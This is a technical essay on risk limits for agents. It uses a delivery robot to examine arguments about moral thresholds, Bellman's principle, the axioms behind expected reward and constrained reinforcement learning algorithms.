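Huemer objects that the contradiction returns if two acts endanger the same person. He adds that a limit per person can allow a massacre while forbidding a far less harmful act. With t at 10 per cent, he imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it with its million inhabitants. The limit forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of a city, because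 each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent.

The random choice of a city is a mixture of policies. Destroying a particular city breaks the limit for all its inhabitants, but an even mixture of the ten attacks meets everyone's limit, just as the office robot's mixture met both of its limits. Huemer's objection is decisive against a limit on each person's risk used alone. It is much weaker if there is also a limit on the harm to society as a whole, although the problem of the trials then applies to that second limit.

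Tarsney defends a risk limit for each choice and denies that combinations of choices have their own, so the sniper may shoot both skiers. But suppose the only way to stop either skier is a single bullet that kills both. That is one choice with a risk of 0.17, so the sniper must let twenty people die. If the sniper could also have shot them separately, Tarsney counts the single bullet as two choices and permits it. He admits that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that every absolutist has to accept something similar.

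To show why, Tarsney starts from a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If one agent may take that risk, then presumably a thousand agents may each take it, and one agent may take it a thousand times, whether over a lifetime or by pressing a thousand buttons. It is then hard to forbid pressing a single button that takes all thousand risks at once, which would kill at least one innocent person with probability 0.99996. Allowing that comes close to allowing a button that is certain to kill ten innocent people and save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is between making a thousand separate choices and making one choice that combines them.

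Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that a theory cannot judge acts solely by comparing each act's own risk with a fixed threshold if it meets four conditions: it judges every act, permits some risks, forbids some acts that are not certain to break the rule, and gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts. The threshold fails because enough permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one. The paper proposes two alternatives. One is to minimise wrongdoing first and consider benefits only to break ties, in which case the delivery robot would always take the slow route. The other is to limit the total value of benefits when they compete with a wrong. If benefits can never be worth more than 100 in total and a violation counts as a loss of 150, then no benefit justifies a certain violation, but a benefit of 0.2 justifies a 0.001 risk of one, because the expected loss is only 0.15.

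Grouping also matters for rules that ignore improbable outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that an agent who ignores every possibility below some probability will act differently depending on how the possibilities are described. A robot that ignored probabilities below 0.001 would consider a 0.0015 chance of entering the zone, but would ignore the same risk if it were split into a 0.00075 chance of entering by the north gate and a 0.00075 chance of entering by the south gate.

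An engineering norm that states the unit its risk limit covers, such as a delivery or a year, avoids the contradiction but not the arbitrariness. Lee-Stronach notes that the proof can fail if one level of description is privileged, and stating a unit privileges one. Under a per-delivery limit, two risky turns share one allowance if they occur in the same delivery but have one each if they occur in successive deliveries. No moral difference explains this, but the operator always knows which acts' risks to add up.

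Huemer's solution is to give a reason of weight W the weight pW when it applies with probability p. This is the same as the fixed penalty λ. It doesn't require choosing a unit over which to count the probability, because expected numbers of violations add up. Two acts with an expected penalty of 0.09λ each have a total expected penalty of 0.18λ, whether the agent considers them one at a time or as a pair.

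### Learning that the risky road is open

Even with a fixed unit, the probability of a violation changes as a run unfolds. Suppose the fast route is closed in nine runs out of ten, and the robot learns whether it is open only at the depot gate. It plans to take the fast route whenever it is open and the slow one otherwise. Before the run, its violation probability is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, so the plan meets the norm exactly. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10, or 8.2. If the robot finds the fast route open, then although nothing has gone wrong, the violation probability for the rest of the plan rises to 0.01, ten times the limit.

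If the robot applied the limit afresh at the gate, it would take the fast route only one time in ten, as it would if the road were always open. The plan that is best at the start is therefore not the best permitted plan at the gate. This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds in ordinary decision processes: the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from every state that the plan can reach. The principle holds for expected reward because an agent that could improve the rest of the plan from some state could make that change in advance and improve the whole plan. With a risk limit, a change permitted from the later state may take the whole plan over the limit, and a part of the plan that would be forbidden on its own may be permitted because other branches are safe.

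Haviv gave an example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* in which the later limit would be looser. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces it. On average, the process may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states in the long run. With probability 0.5, it enters a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise it reaches a state where the agent chooses between a cautious action, which earns $10 per step, and a bold one, which earns $20 per step and leads to bad states 10 per cent of the time.

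The bold action alone is within the limit, so an agent that started at the choice would take it. An agent that started earlier is not allowed to, because the average would be 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10, or 15 per cent, which is over the limit. It gives up $10 per step because of a region it can no longer enter by the time it chooses. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) treats this as a fault in the form of the limit and recommends requiring the limit to hold along each path instead of on average, which restores Bellman's principle.

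Chong and colleagues show that the rest of the plan is still optimal, but for a different limit. Suppose the agent reaches a branch with probability q, and the violation probability is w in runs that miss the branch. For a limit ε on the whole run, the violation probability v within the branch must satisfy

qv + (1 − q)w ≤ ε, so v ≤ (ε − (1 − q)w) / q.

At the robot's gate, the remaining limit is 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, which equals the risk of the fast route. In Haviv's example, the same formula gives (0.125 − 0.1)/0.5, or 5 per cent, which excludes the bold action. The limit changes along the way, but Chong and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the penalty for risk (the Lagrange multiplier) is the same at every state the plan reaches. For instance, a robot with a penalty of 100 per violation would choose the fast route both before the run and at the gate.

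The remaining limit can become absurdly high in unlikely branches. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time and would be broke 20 per cent of the time without winning the lottery. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the remaining limit for a winner is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01, or 1,020 per cent. The winner would be allowed to squander everything, only because winning was so improbable. Likewise, a robot whose other routes were perfectly safe could plan to always drive through the pedestrian zone in any situation that arises in at most one run in a thousand.

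### Demanding the limit at every moment

A designer can rule out such plans by applying the limit again whenever the robot learns something, for example with a nested formula. But a limit that must hold at every moment of every run forbids any route that could lead into the zone, because the probability of a violation is 1 at the moment the robot enters. The designer therefore has to choose the moments at which the limit applies, such as those at which the robot still has a decision to make.

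If the limit applies at the gate, the robot may take the open road only one time in ten. Its expected reward falls from 8.2 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 8.2, or 8.02, so it loses most of the benefit of the fast route. Its violation probability over all runs falls to 0.0001, which leaves nine tenths of the permitted risk unused. Whether the added protection justifies the lost reward depends on whom the norm protects. A city that counts intrusions over thousands of deliveries cares about the average, while people who use the zone on days when the road is open face the higher probability for those days.

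In some situations, no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the robot's brakes fail in one run out of a hundred, and its safest option is then to coast to a stop, with a 2 per cent chance of entering the zone. Brake failures add only 0.0002 to the risk of the whole run, but once the brakes have failed, every option breaks a limit of 0.001. The limit alone then gives no reason to prefer coasting to an option with a 50 per cent risk, since both break it. Lee-Stronach proves that any fixed threshold has this defect, so the designer also needs a rule for when no option complies, such as minimising the risk.

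Haviv's example has the same problem. If the limit of 12.5 per cent must hold on every path, no policy is acceptable, because half of all runs enter the region where the risk is 20 per cent whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. The agent may then take the bold action, and would choose it from either starting point. But this changes the norm, since the average risk over all runs is again 15 per cent. It would suit a regulator who wants to judge the agent's choices, but not one who has to keep the total harm below a fixed level.

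Applying the limit again to each new plan can also make an agent less safe, if each plan gets a new allowance. Suppose the robot revises its plan ten times during a delivery. Each new plan carries a risk of 0.001 on the next stretch and none afterwards, so it complies when the robot makes it. But the probability of a violation over the whole delivery is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. To prevent this, the robot has to keep track of how much of the original allowance it has used, or the designer has to make it keep to its first plan.

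## Whether a limit on risk is a rational goal

No expected reward ranks policies in the same order as the goal "meet the limit, then earn as much as possible". Some researchers conclude that reward is too limited a way to express goals, while others conclude that such a goal is not rational. Much of the dispute concerns the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s as conditions for rational choice under uncertainty.

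### The axioms behind expected reward

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For a learning agent, an outcome is a run, and every policy produces a lottery over runs. In the table, A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | What it requires of all lotteries A, B and C |
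|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | For every p between 0 and 1 (exclusive), A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then for some p the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function on outcomes has a higher average for the better of any two lotteries. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains how the proof constructs this function. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, any other outcome is as good as some lottery between those two, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, replacing an outcome with its equivalent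 lottery never changes how good a larger lottery is, so utilities can be averaged.

A utility for whole runs is a trajectory-level reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what else is needed for a Markov reward. Under the four axioms alone, a designer can pay the agent at each step for the change in utility that the step brings, but this payment may depend on the entire history. They therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t placed before every run. The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for which the following two lotteries are equally good, whatever A and B are:

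1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

Written with utilities, this becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B)).

An opening step may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but never reverse it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had used a weaker condition, memorylessness, which also allows a step to magnify the difference. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a run has the form

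u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is the rest of the run, r is a Markov reward and γ(t) is a discount that may vary from step to step.

A preference for a lower violation probability can satisfy all five axioms. For the rule "never enter the zone", let r = −1 and γ = 0 for a step into the zone, and r = 0 and γ = 1 for every other step. The utility is then −1 for every run that enters the zone and 0 for all others.

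The rule "never enter the zone after the alarm" breaks only the fifth axiom. Entering the zone is harmless without an alarm, so the difference in utility between entering and staying out is zero. Multiplying that difference by γ(t) leaves it at zero after the alarm, when entering should matter. The rule that an operator must set the two valves to opposite positions breaks the same axiom, because "shut" is the better setting for the second valve if the first is open and the worse one if the first is shut. Adding memory to the state solves the problem for both rules, but it doesn't help with a risk limit, which breaks other axioms.

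### How the two routes break independence and continuity

The delivery robot's slow route earns a reward of 8 without risk. Its fast route earns 10, but its violation probability of 0.01 exceeds the limit. If the robot's goal is to meet the limit and then maximise reward, the slow route is better.

Each route can be mixed with the slow one, so that the robot takes the slow route in 95 per cent of runs and the given route in the other 5 per cent. Mixing the slow route with itself changes nothing, so the reward is still 8. Mixing the fast route with the slow one gives a reward of 8.1 and a violation probability of 0.0005, which is within the limit. The mixture that includes the fast route is now better, so the goal violates independence.

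The limit violates continuity. A mixture that follows the fast route in a tenth of runs lies exactly at the limit. Its reward of 8.2 makes it better than the slow route, whose reward is 8, and the slow route is better than the fast one, which breaks the limit. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst of these three options to be exactly as good as the slow route. But adding any extra chance of the fast route breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than the slow route, while adding none leaves it better, so no such mixture exists.

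A bare limit, which only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, violates independence but not continuity. The slow route is acceptable and the fast one is not, but after the 95 per cent mixing both are acceptable and therefore tie. Continuity holds because, with only two classes, the middle lottery always ties with the best or the worst. Every risk limit that permits some but not all of the available risk therefore violates independence.

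Bowling and colleagues show both violations in an environment where the agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. The agent must maximise the average of a reward r₁ while keeping the average of r₂ at or above zero.

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The example for independence is correct. An even lottery between RL and RR meets the constraint and LL does not, so the lottery is better. If the lottery and LL are each mixed half and half with RR, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one containing LL is better because it earns 0.5 while the other earns 0.25.

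Their example for continuity mistakenly treats RR as violating the constraint, although its r₂ is 1. The example works if LL is the violating outcome instead. An even lottery between RL and RR, which earns 0.5, is better than an even lottery between LR and RR, which earns 0, and both are better than LL. Any mixture of the first lottery with LL has a negative average r₂ and so violates the constraint, which means no mixture ties with the second lottery.

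### The case that such goals are not rational

Bowling and colleagues conclude from these violations that constrained decision processes do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". They state the conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true, rather than affirming or rejecting it. A goal that breaks the axioms does not meet those conditions.

How much this counts against risk limits depends on whether independence is a condition of rationality. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom once made people sceptical of the whole theory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining a mixture as a two-stage process. Suppose someone has already tossed the robot's coin but not yet revealed the result. The robot will take the slow route with probability 0.95 whatever it decides now, and with probability 0.05 it will take whichever route it chooses, slow or fast. Its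 choice matters only in the second case, where it prefers the slow route, so it should choose the slow route now.

On this view, the robot should never toss a coin to use up its permitted risk. If slow is better than fast, the independence axiom implies that slow is also better than any mixture of the two. An agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to randomise either.

The defence depends on the robot being able to judge each branch separately. Under a risk limit it cannot, because the 5 per cent risk is acceptable only if the other 95 per cent is safe. A city that counts intrusions per thousand deliveries has an ordinary reason to consider all the branches together. But the robot then has to accept that its plan may look wrong once it knows which branch it is in, as happened at the depot gate.

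Another objection is that psychologists have found that people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people may behave irrationally even if their goals are rational. That reply does not cover a limit in a written regulation, because the limit is a stated goal rather than a mistake in pursuing one.

One can accept both the axioms and the limit by treating the limit as a restriction on the robot's options instead of as part of its preferences. A shopper with a fixed budget may prefer a car to a bicycle and still rationally buy the bicycle. Likewise, the delivery company may always prefer the fast route and choose the slow one only because the city forbids the other. If the city allows the fast route in one run out of ten, the company takes it that often, and its preference for speed has not changed. The company then has good reason to toss the coin, because this raises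 its expected reward by 0.2.

The question is then whether the city is rational to set a limit. If each intrusion causes the same harm and the city weighs that harm against the value of deliveries, the harm acts like a fixed penalty. The city should want the robot to take the fast route every time if the penalty is below 200 units of reward per intrusion, and never if it is above 200. The coin is never better than both routes. Such a city might still set a limit for practical reasons, for example because it doesn't know what the deliveries are worth or can't charge for intrusions, but expected reward can express the purpose the limit serves.

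### The case that reward is too narrow

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári starts instead from the problems designers want to solve, which he says are usually easiest to state with several objectives. A government may want to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, or a robot may have to succeed at a task with a certain frequency while keeping its running costs low. Because a constrained problem generally can't be turned into one with a single combined reward, he concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" unless the problem has no such constraints.

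Skalse and Abate likewise treat constrained tasks as intuitive and useful, and count their results as limits on what reward can express. They consider the axiomatic results hard to use in practice, so they study particular kinds of task directly. They also point out that most algorithms for reward learning, which infer a reward from human preferences or behaviour, assume that a Markov reward explains the data. If the people who supply the data apply risk limits, that assumption is false, whether or not the limits are rational.

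In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that reward maximisation is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They claimed that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and both risk-seeking and risk-averse utilities. They regarded multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as solutions to special cases and preferred a general method based on one cumulative reward. Vamplew and colleagues disputed this preference in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

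Silver and his co-authors are right about the items they list, provided that the state records whatever the reward needs, such as the running total for a risk-averse utility. But their list doesn't include a risk limit. A weighted combination subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, and a risk-averse utility scores each run separately. Neither depends on how much of the permitted risk other runs have used.

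People who accept constrained problems as they stand hold that the robot should toss the coin, because the best permitted policy may have to randomise. Their argument shows that such goals are useful to designers. But a goal can be useful and easy to state and still lead an agent to regret its plans, so this does not refute the argument from the unrevealed coin. Anyone who rejects independence has to explain why that regret is acceptable. They could point to the city's interest in totals, but that would not convince someone who lives beside the fast route and wants every delivery to be safe.

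### Giving up continuity but keeping independence

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) take a middle position in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, based on a theorem by Hausner (1954). If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, a list of expected utilities can represent them. The agent compares two lists in lexicographic order, as a dictionary orders words, and prefers the one with the higher utility at the first entry where they differ.

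They apply the theorem to safety by adding an axiom called "Safety First". Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every completely safe one. The utility then has two entries. A safe run scores 0 in the first entry and its ordinary utility in the second, while an unsafe run scores −1 and 0. After averaging, the first entry is minus the probability of an unsafe run, and the second matters only when two policies are equally safe.

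In their illustration, an agent takes four steps along a row of states. Leaving some of these states carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome. In one state, the agent gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. In another, where both directions are equally safe, it chooses the higher reward.

This goal violates continuity. Suppose the robot has two slow routes that avoid the zone, worth 8 and 7. Both are better than the fast route. But a mixture of the route worth 8 and the fast route is worse than the route worth 7, however small the chance of taking the fast route. Independence still holds, because each entry in the list is an average.

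Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking of two rewards, except in degenerate cases, such as when both rewards rank all policies identically. For example, with a penalty of 300 per violation, a mixture that takes the fast route 5 per cent of the time and otherwise the slow route worth 8 earns 7.95 after the penalty, so it ranks above the safe route worth 7. The penalty still selects the right optimal policy, however, and some fixed penalty always does so for an absolute ban in a known, finite environment. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly concede that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

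Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite decision process with discounting, a lexicographic agent always has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. In their view, constrained processes lack this guarantee because they violate the independence axiom, which lexicographic processes satisfy.

But this agent avoids the coin by refusing to use the permitted risk. It treats 0.0002 as worse than 0.0001, although the robot's norm accepts both. If a route with a violation probability of 0.0001 earned 1 and a route with 0.0002 earned 100, the lexicographic agent would choose the route that earns 1. The designer also cannot make "the limit holds" the first entry in the list, because each entry has to be an average over runs, and whether a policy meets a limit is not such an average. Giving up continuity therefore allows the goal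 "be as safe as possible, then maximise reward", but not a limit of one in a thousand. Shakerinava and colleagues say that goals with no trade-off between objectives may be less common in practice.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational agent may violate independence because it cares about how outcomes are spread, and especially about the worst ones. In her theory, an agent has a utility for each outcome and also a risk function r, which determines how much a chance of doing better counts. For a lottery with two outcomes, in which p is the probability of the better one, the value is

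u(worse) + r(p) (u(better) − u(worse)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability. With more outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive gain in utility, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

For example, suppose a slow run is worth 8, a fast run without an intrusion 10, and a fast run with one −140. The fast route's expected utility is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 140, or 8.5, so an ordinary maximiser takes it. With r(p) = p², the fast route's value is −140 + 0.99² × 150, or about 7.0, so the cautious agent takes the slow route.

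The cautious agent does not want the coin either, because the mixture that takes the fast route one time in ten has a value of about 7.7, compared with 8 for the slow route. No mixture has a higher value than its better part under any convex risk function, meaning one whose slope never falls as p rises, because the value of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the values of its parts. CVaR, which ranks policies by the average of their worst outcomes, is an extreme case of the same idea. It measures cost, so lower is better, and a mixture's CVaR is never lower than the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts.

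Buchak's position therefore supports concern for the tail, but not a fixed limit. With r(p) = p², the value of a policy changes smoothly with its risk, with no jump at 0.001. Anyone defending the limit needs a further reason for drawing a line there.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a different way of accounting for spread, in which the agent maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. In their example, the agent randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1, then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A memoryless policy cannot do this. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and say that adding memory to the state solves it.

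Memory does let a Markov reward select the right policy in that example, but a penalty on variance also breaks independence. Suppose the penalty is 4 times the variance. A sure total of 1 has a value of 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 has a value of 1.5 − 4 × 0.25, or 0.5, so the sure total is better. Mixing each option half and half with a total of 5 reverses the preference, because the mixture with the sure total has a value of −13 and the other has a value of −9.5. Therefore no reward, with or without memory, can rank all lotteries as an agent with this penalty does.

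### Objections to the coin

A designer who decides that tossing the coin is rational may still have trouble defending it in public. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that rolls a die to choose what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. He expects the same questions in other engineering applications, such as autonomous driving. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can make the result reproducible, but they do not solve the problems of accountability and explainability.

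If the delivery robot injures someone in the pedestrian zone, the company can replay the coin toss to show that it was genuine, and can defend the policy as a whole because it met the city's limit. But it cannot give a reason why this delivery, rather than the one before it, went past the zone. People do accept some random decisions, such as which travellers a customs officer searches, but there the randomness itself is useful because it stops smugglers from predicting the search. The robot's coin toss only raises the average reward from 8 to 8.2.

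Banning coins can be expensive in other cases. Szepesvári notes that the loss from using only deterministic policies can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst. He also explains why such policies can be hard to find. Checking whether any deterministic, memoryless policy meets a set of constraints on expected reward is NP-hard, which he shows with the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Let each town be a state and each road an action, and pay a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves the starting town. With N towns and a discount factor γ, a deterministic policy that makes the full round trip collects its reward every N steps, for a total of

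1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1 − γᴺ).

A deterministic policy that returns sooner earns more, and one that never returns earns only 1. If one constraint requires at least the total a round trip earns and another requires at most that total, a deterministic policy therefore satisfies both exactly when it makes a round trip. A fast method for checking such constraints would also solve the round-trip problem, which has no known fast method.

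The company may be able to choose the route using a fact about the delivery instead of a coin. If one parcel in ten is urgent, the robot can take the fast route for urgent parcels and the slow route for the rest. Its average violation probability is again 0.001, the company can explain every choice, and the fast route goes to the customers who gain most from it. The risk is 0.01 once the robot knows that the parcel is urgent, but it is also 0.01 once a coin has landed on the fast route, so anyone who accepts the coin has little reason to reject this rule.

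## Algorithms that meet a risk limit without one fixed reward

The delivery robot's best permitted policy takes the fast route in one delivery out of ten, and no fixed penalty makes that policy the only optimum. Several kinds of algorithm can still find or approximate such a policy, either by keeping the limit separate from the reward or by changing the reward as they run. Some of their guarantees cover a single policy, while others cover only an average of many policies or the long-run record of one agent.

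### Solving for visit counts

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming is the most direct method. The unknowns are the policy's expected visit counts x(s, a). For a task that is sure to end, the program is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every non-final state s,

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ ε, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and c(s, a) is the probability that taking a in s causes the run's first violation. The equation means that the agent leaves each state as often as it arrives there. The line containing ε is the only addition to the problem of maximising a fixed reward.

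The robot has one decision, so its program is to maximise 8x₁ + 10x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 0.01x₂ ≤ 0.001, where x₁ and x₂ are the expected numbers of times it uses the slow and fast routes. The solution is x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, with a reward of 8.2. The designer turns visit counts into a policy by having the agent choose each action in a state with probability proportional to its count.

The possible visit counts form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies. An expected reward always reaches its maximum at a corner. The risk limit cuts off part of the polytope and creates a new corner, which for the robot is the mixture with p = 0.1.

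In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) extend the method to several probability limits at once. They add the current state of each formula's automaton to the state of the decision process, so that every limit becomes a limit on the probability of reaching certain states, and then solve a linear program. Their algorithm finds a policy that meets all the limits or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the decision process.

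In their example, an agent chooses among three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If the agent must reach target 1 with probability at least 0.55 and target 2 with probability at least 0.25, no single action meets both limits, but choosing between the first and third actions with equal probability meets them exactly.

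The method also covers limits joined by "or". For the coffee-or-tea norm, the designer can solve one program for each drink and accept a solution to either. The number of programs can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The full trade-off curve between two probabilities can have too many corners to list in polynomial time, but Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate it to any chosen accuracy.

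### Multipliers that move during learning

A learning agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. Primal-dual algorithms train it on the penalised reward J(π) − λV(π), but adjust the multiplier λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V − ε)).

V is the current policy's violation probability and η is the step size. The penalty rises when V is above the risk limit and falls when V is below it.

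Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 1,000, finds the best policy in each round and chooses the slow route if there is a tie. Each round on the fast route raises λ by 9, and each round on the slow route lowers it by 1. The robot takes the fast route for 23 rounds, until λ passes the break-even value of 200. It soon settles into a cycle of one fast round followed by nine slow ones. If the designer stops training after a fast round, the final policy has ten times the permitted risk. If training stops after a slow round, the policy meets the limit but gives up the extra reward of 0.2. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 200, but the robot still switches between the two routes.

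The average of these policies does better. Adding up the changes in λ over K rounds gives

average of V ≤ ε + λ_K / (ηK),

where λ_K is the multiplier after the last round. As long as λ stays bounded, the excess shrinks towards zero. In the example, the average violation probability is 0.0012 after 1,000 rounds and about 0.001002 after 100,000.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, describe the general procedure as a game. In each round, a "cost player" chooses a reward based on the visit counts so far, and a "policy player" responds with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The game can solve any problem of minimising a convex function of the visit counts, such as imitating an expert or visiting all states as evenly as possible, and it can also handle convex limits. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward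 has the same optimal policies, because the goals require randomness, so the reward has to change from round to round.

Their guarantee depends on each player's regret, which is how much worse it does per round, on average, than the best single choice in hindsight. The averaged policy's distance from the optimum is at most the sum of the two regrets. With standard algorithms this sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

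To use the average, the designer can either store all the policies and pick one at random before each run, or average their visit counts and calculate a single policy from the result. The guarantee does not cover averaging the parameters of neural networks, which is a different operation.

Averaging can fail for a CVaR limit, because a mixture of two acceptable policies may be unacceptable. An algorithm for CVaR therefore has to find a single policy that complies. Chow and colleagues do this by adjusting three things during training: the policy's parameters, the multiplier λ and the cost level s in

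expected task cost + λ( s + E[(C − s)⁺] / β − d ).

As before, C is the cost of a run, β the fraction of worst runs and d the limit. After each batch of runs, the algorithm lowers s if fewer than a fraction β of runs cost more than s, and raises it if more do. It changes the policy's parameters in the direction that reduces the whole expression. It then raises λ if the bracket is positive and lowers λ if negative. For a chance constraint, the bracket contains the violation probability minus its limit, and there is no s to adjust.

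Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, meaning that no small change to the parameters gives a better permitted policy. This guarantee is weaker than the one for averaged policies. Under a CVaR limit, the acceptable policies can form separate groups, and the algorithm may converge to a policy in a worse group. Chow and colleagues tested the method on personalised advertising and report that it kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target.

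### Keeping the multiplier in use after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policies keep switching and make the switching part of the agent's behaviour. They add λ to the state and train a single policy to act well for every value of λ. Since λ is an input, an ordinary learning algorithm can train this policy. After training, the agent continues to update λ from its own record, and the new value determines how cautiously it acts next.

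They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's long-run averages meet all the limits. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit by some margin. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best the limits permit, where B is an upper bound on how far one step's result can be from its limit. They stress that the theorem doesn't apply if the designer stops updating λ and keeps the current policy.

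Suppose the delivery robot uses this method with η = 1,000 and counts each delivery as one step. λ rises by 999 after a delivery in which the robot enters the zone, and falls by 1 after any other delivery, though never below 0. The robot takes the fast route whenever λ is below 200. It therefore stays on the fast route until it enters the zone, then takes the slow route for the next 800 to 1,000 deliveries. Over time it takes the fast route in about 10 per cent of deliveries and enters the zone in slightly fewer than one in a thousand.

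This record meets the city's limit if the city counts intrusions per thousand deliveries. But given the robot's history, the next delivery always has a violation probability of either 0 or 0.01. For the first delivery it is 0.01, because λ starts at 0. The method therefore doesn't meet a norm that applies to each delivery separately.

A smaller step size gives a better guarantee on reward but leads to more intrusions early on. For the robot, B is about 1, so guaranteeing a reward within 0.01 of the best requires a step size of η = 0.02. Starting from λ = 0, the robot would then take the fast route about 1.1 million times, with about 11,000 intrusions, before λ reached 200. The designer could start λ near 200, but would first have to estimate the break-even penalty.

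### Keeping the remaining risk in the state

Another approach stores how much risk the agent may still take. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, has the agent choose an action together with a risk budget for each possible next state. If the present budget is b, the choice must satisfy

c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b,

where c(s, a) is the risk of the step itself and b(s′) is the budget for next state s′.

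This rule solves the problem at the depot gate. The robot starts with a budget of 0.001 and can assign 0.01 to the one run in ten when the fast route is open and 0 to the rest. Bellman's principle holds again because the best continuation depends only on the state and its budget. The agent maximises an ordinary reward, and the limit restricts its choices.

Computing the best choices is difficult because budgets can take a huge number of values, and dividing one among the next states is at least as hard as the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items within a weight limit). McMahan therefore rounds the budgets to multiples of a small unit and divides each budget among the next states, one state at a time. For any chosen tolerance, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the limit and exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance. The algorithm runs in polynomial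 time when the number of limits is fixed, the first such result for chance constraints on accumulated cost. Finding a policy that meets such a constraint exactly is NP-hard, even if the policy may randomise.

The designer must choose the tolerance carefully when the limit is small. With a limit of 0.001, a tolerance of 0.001 would let the robot's violation probability reach 0.002. The designer can instead set the limit to 0.0009 and the tolerance to 0.0001, which keeps the true probability within 0.001. But for a single limit, the bound on running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states, the seventh power of the number of steps and the inverse cube of the tolerance. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 64, so the theorem mainly shows that an efficient method exists in principle, rather than providing a practical one.

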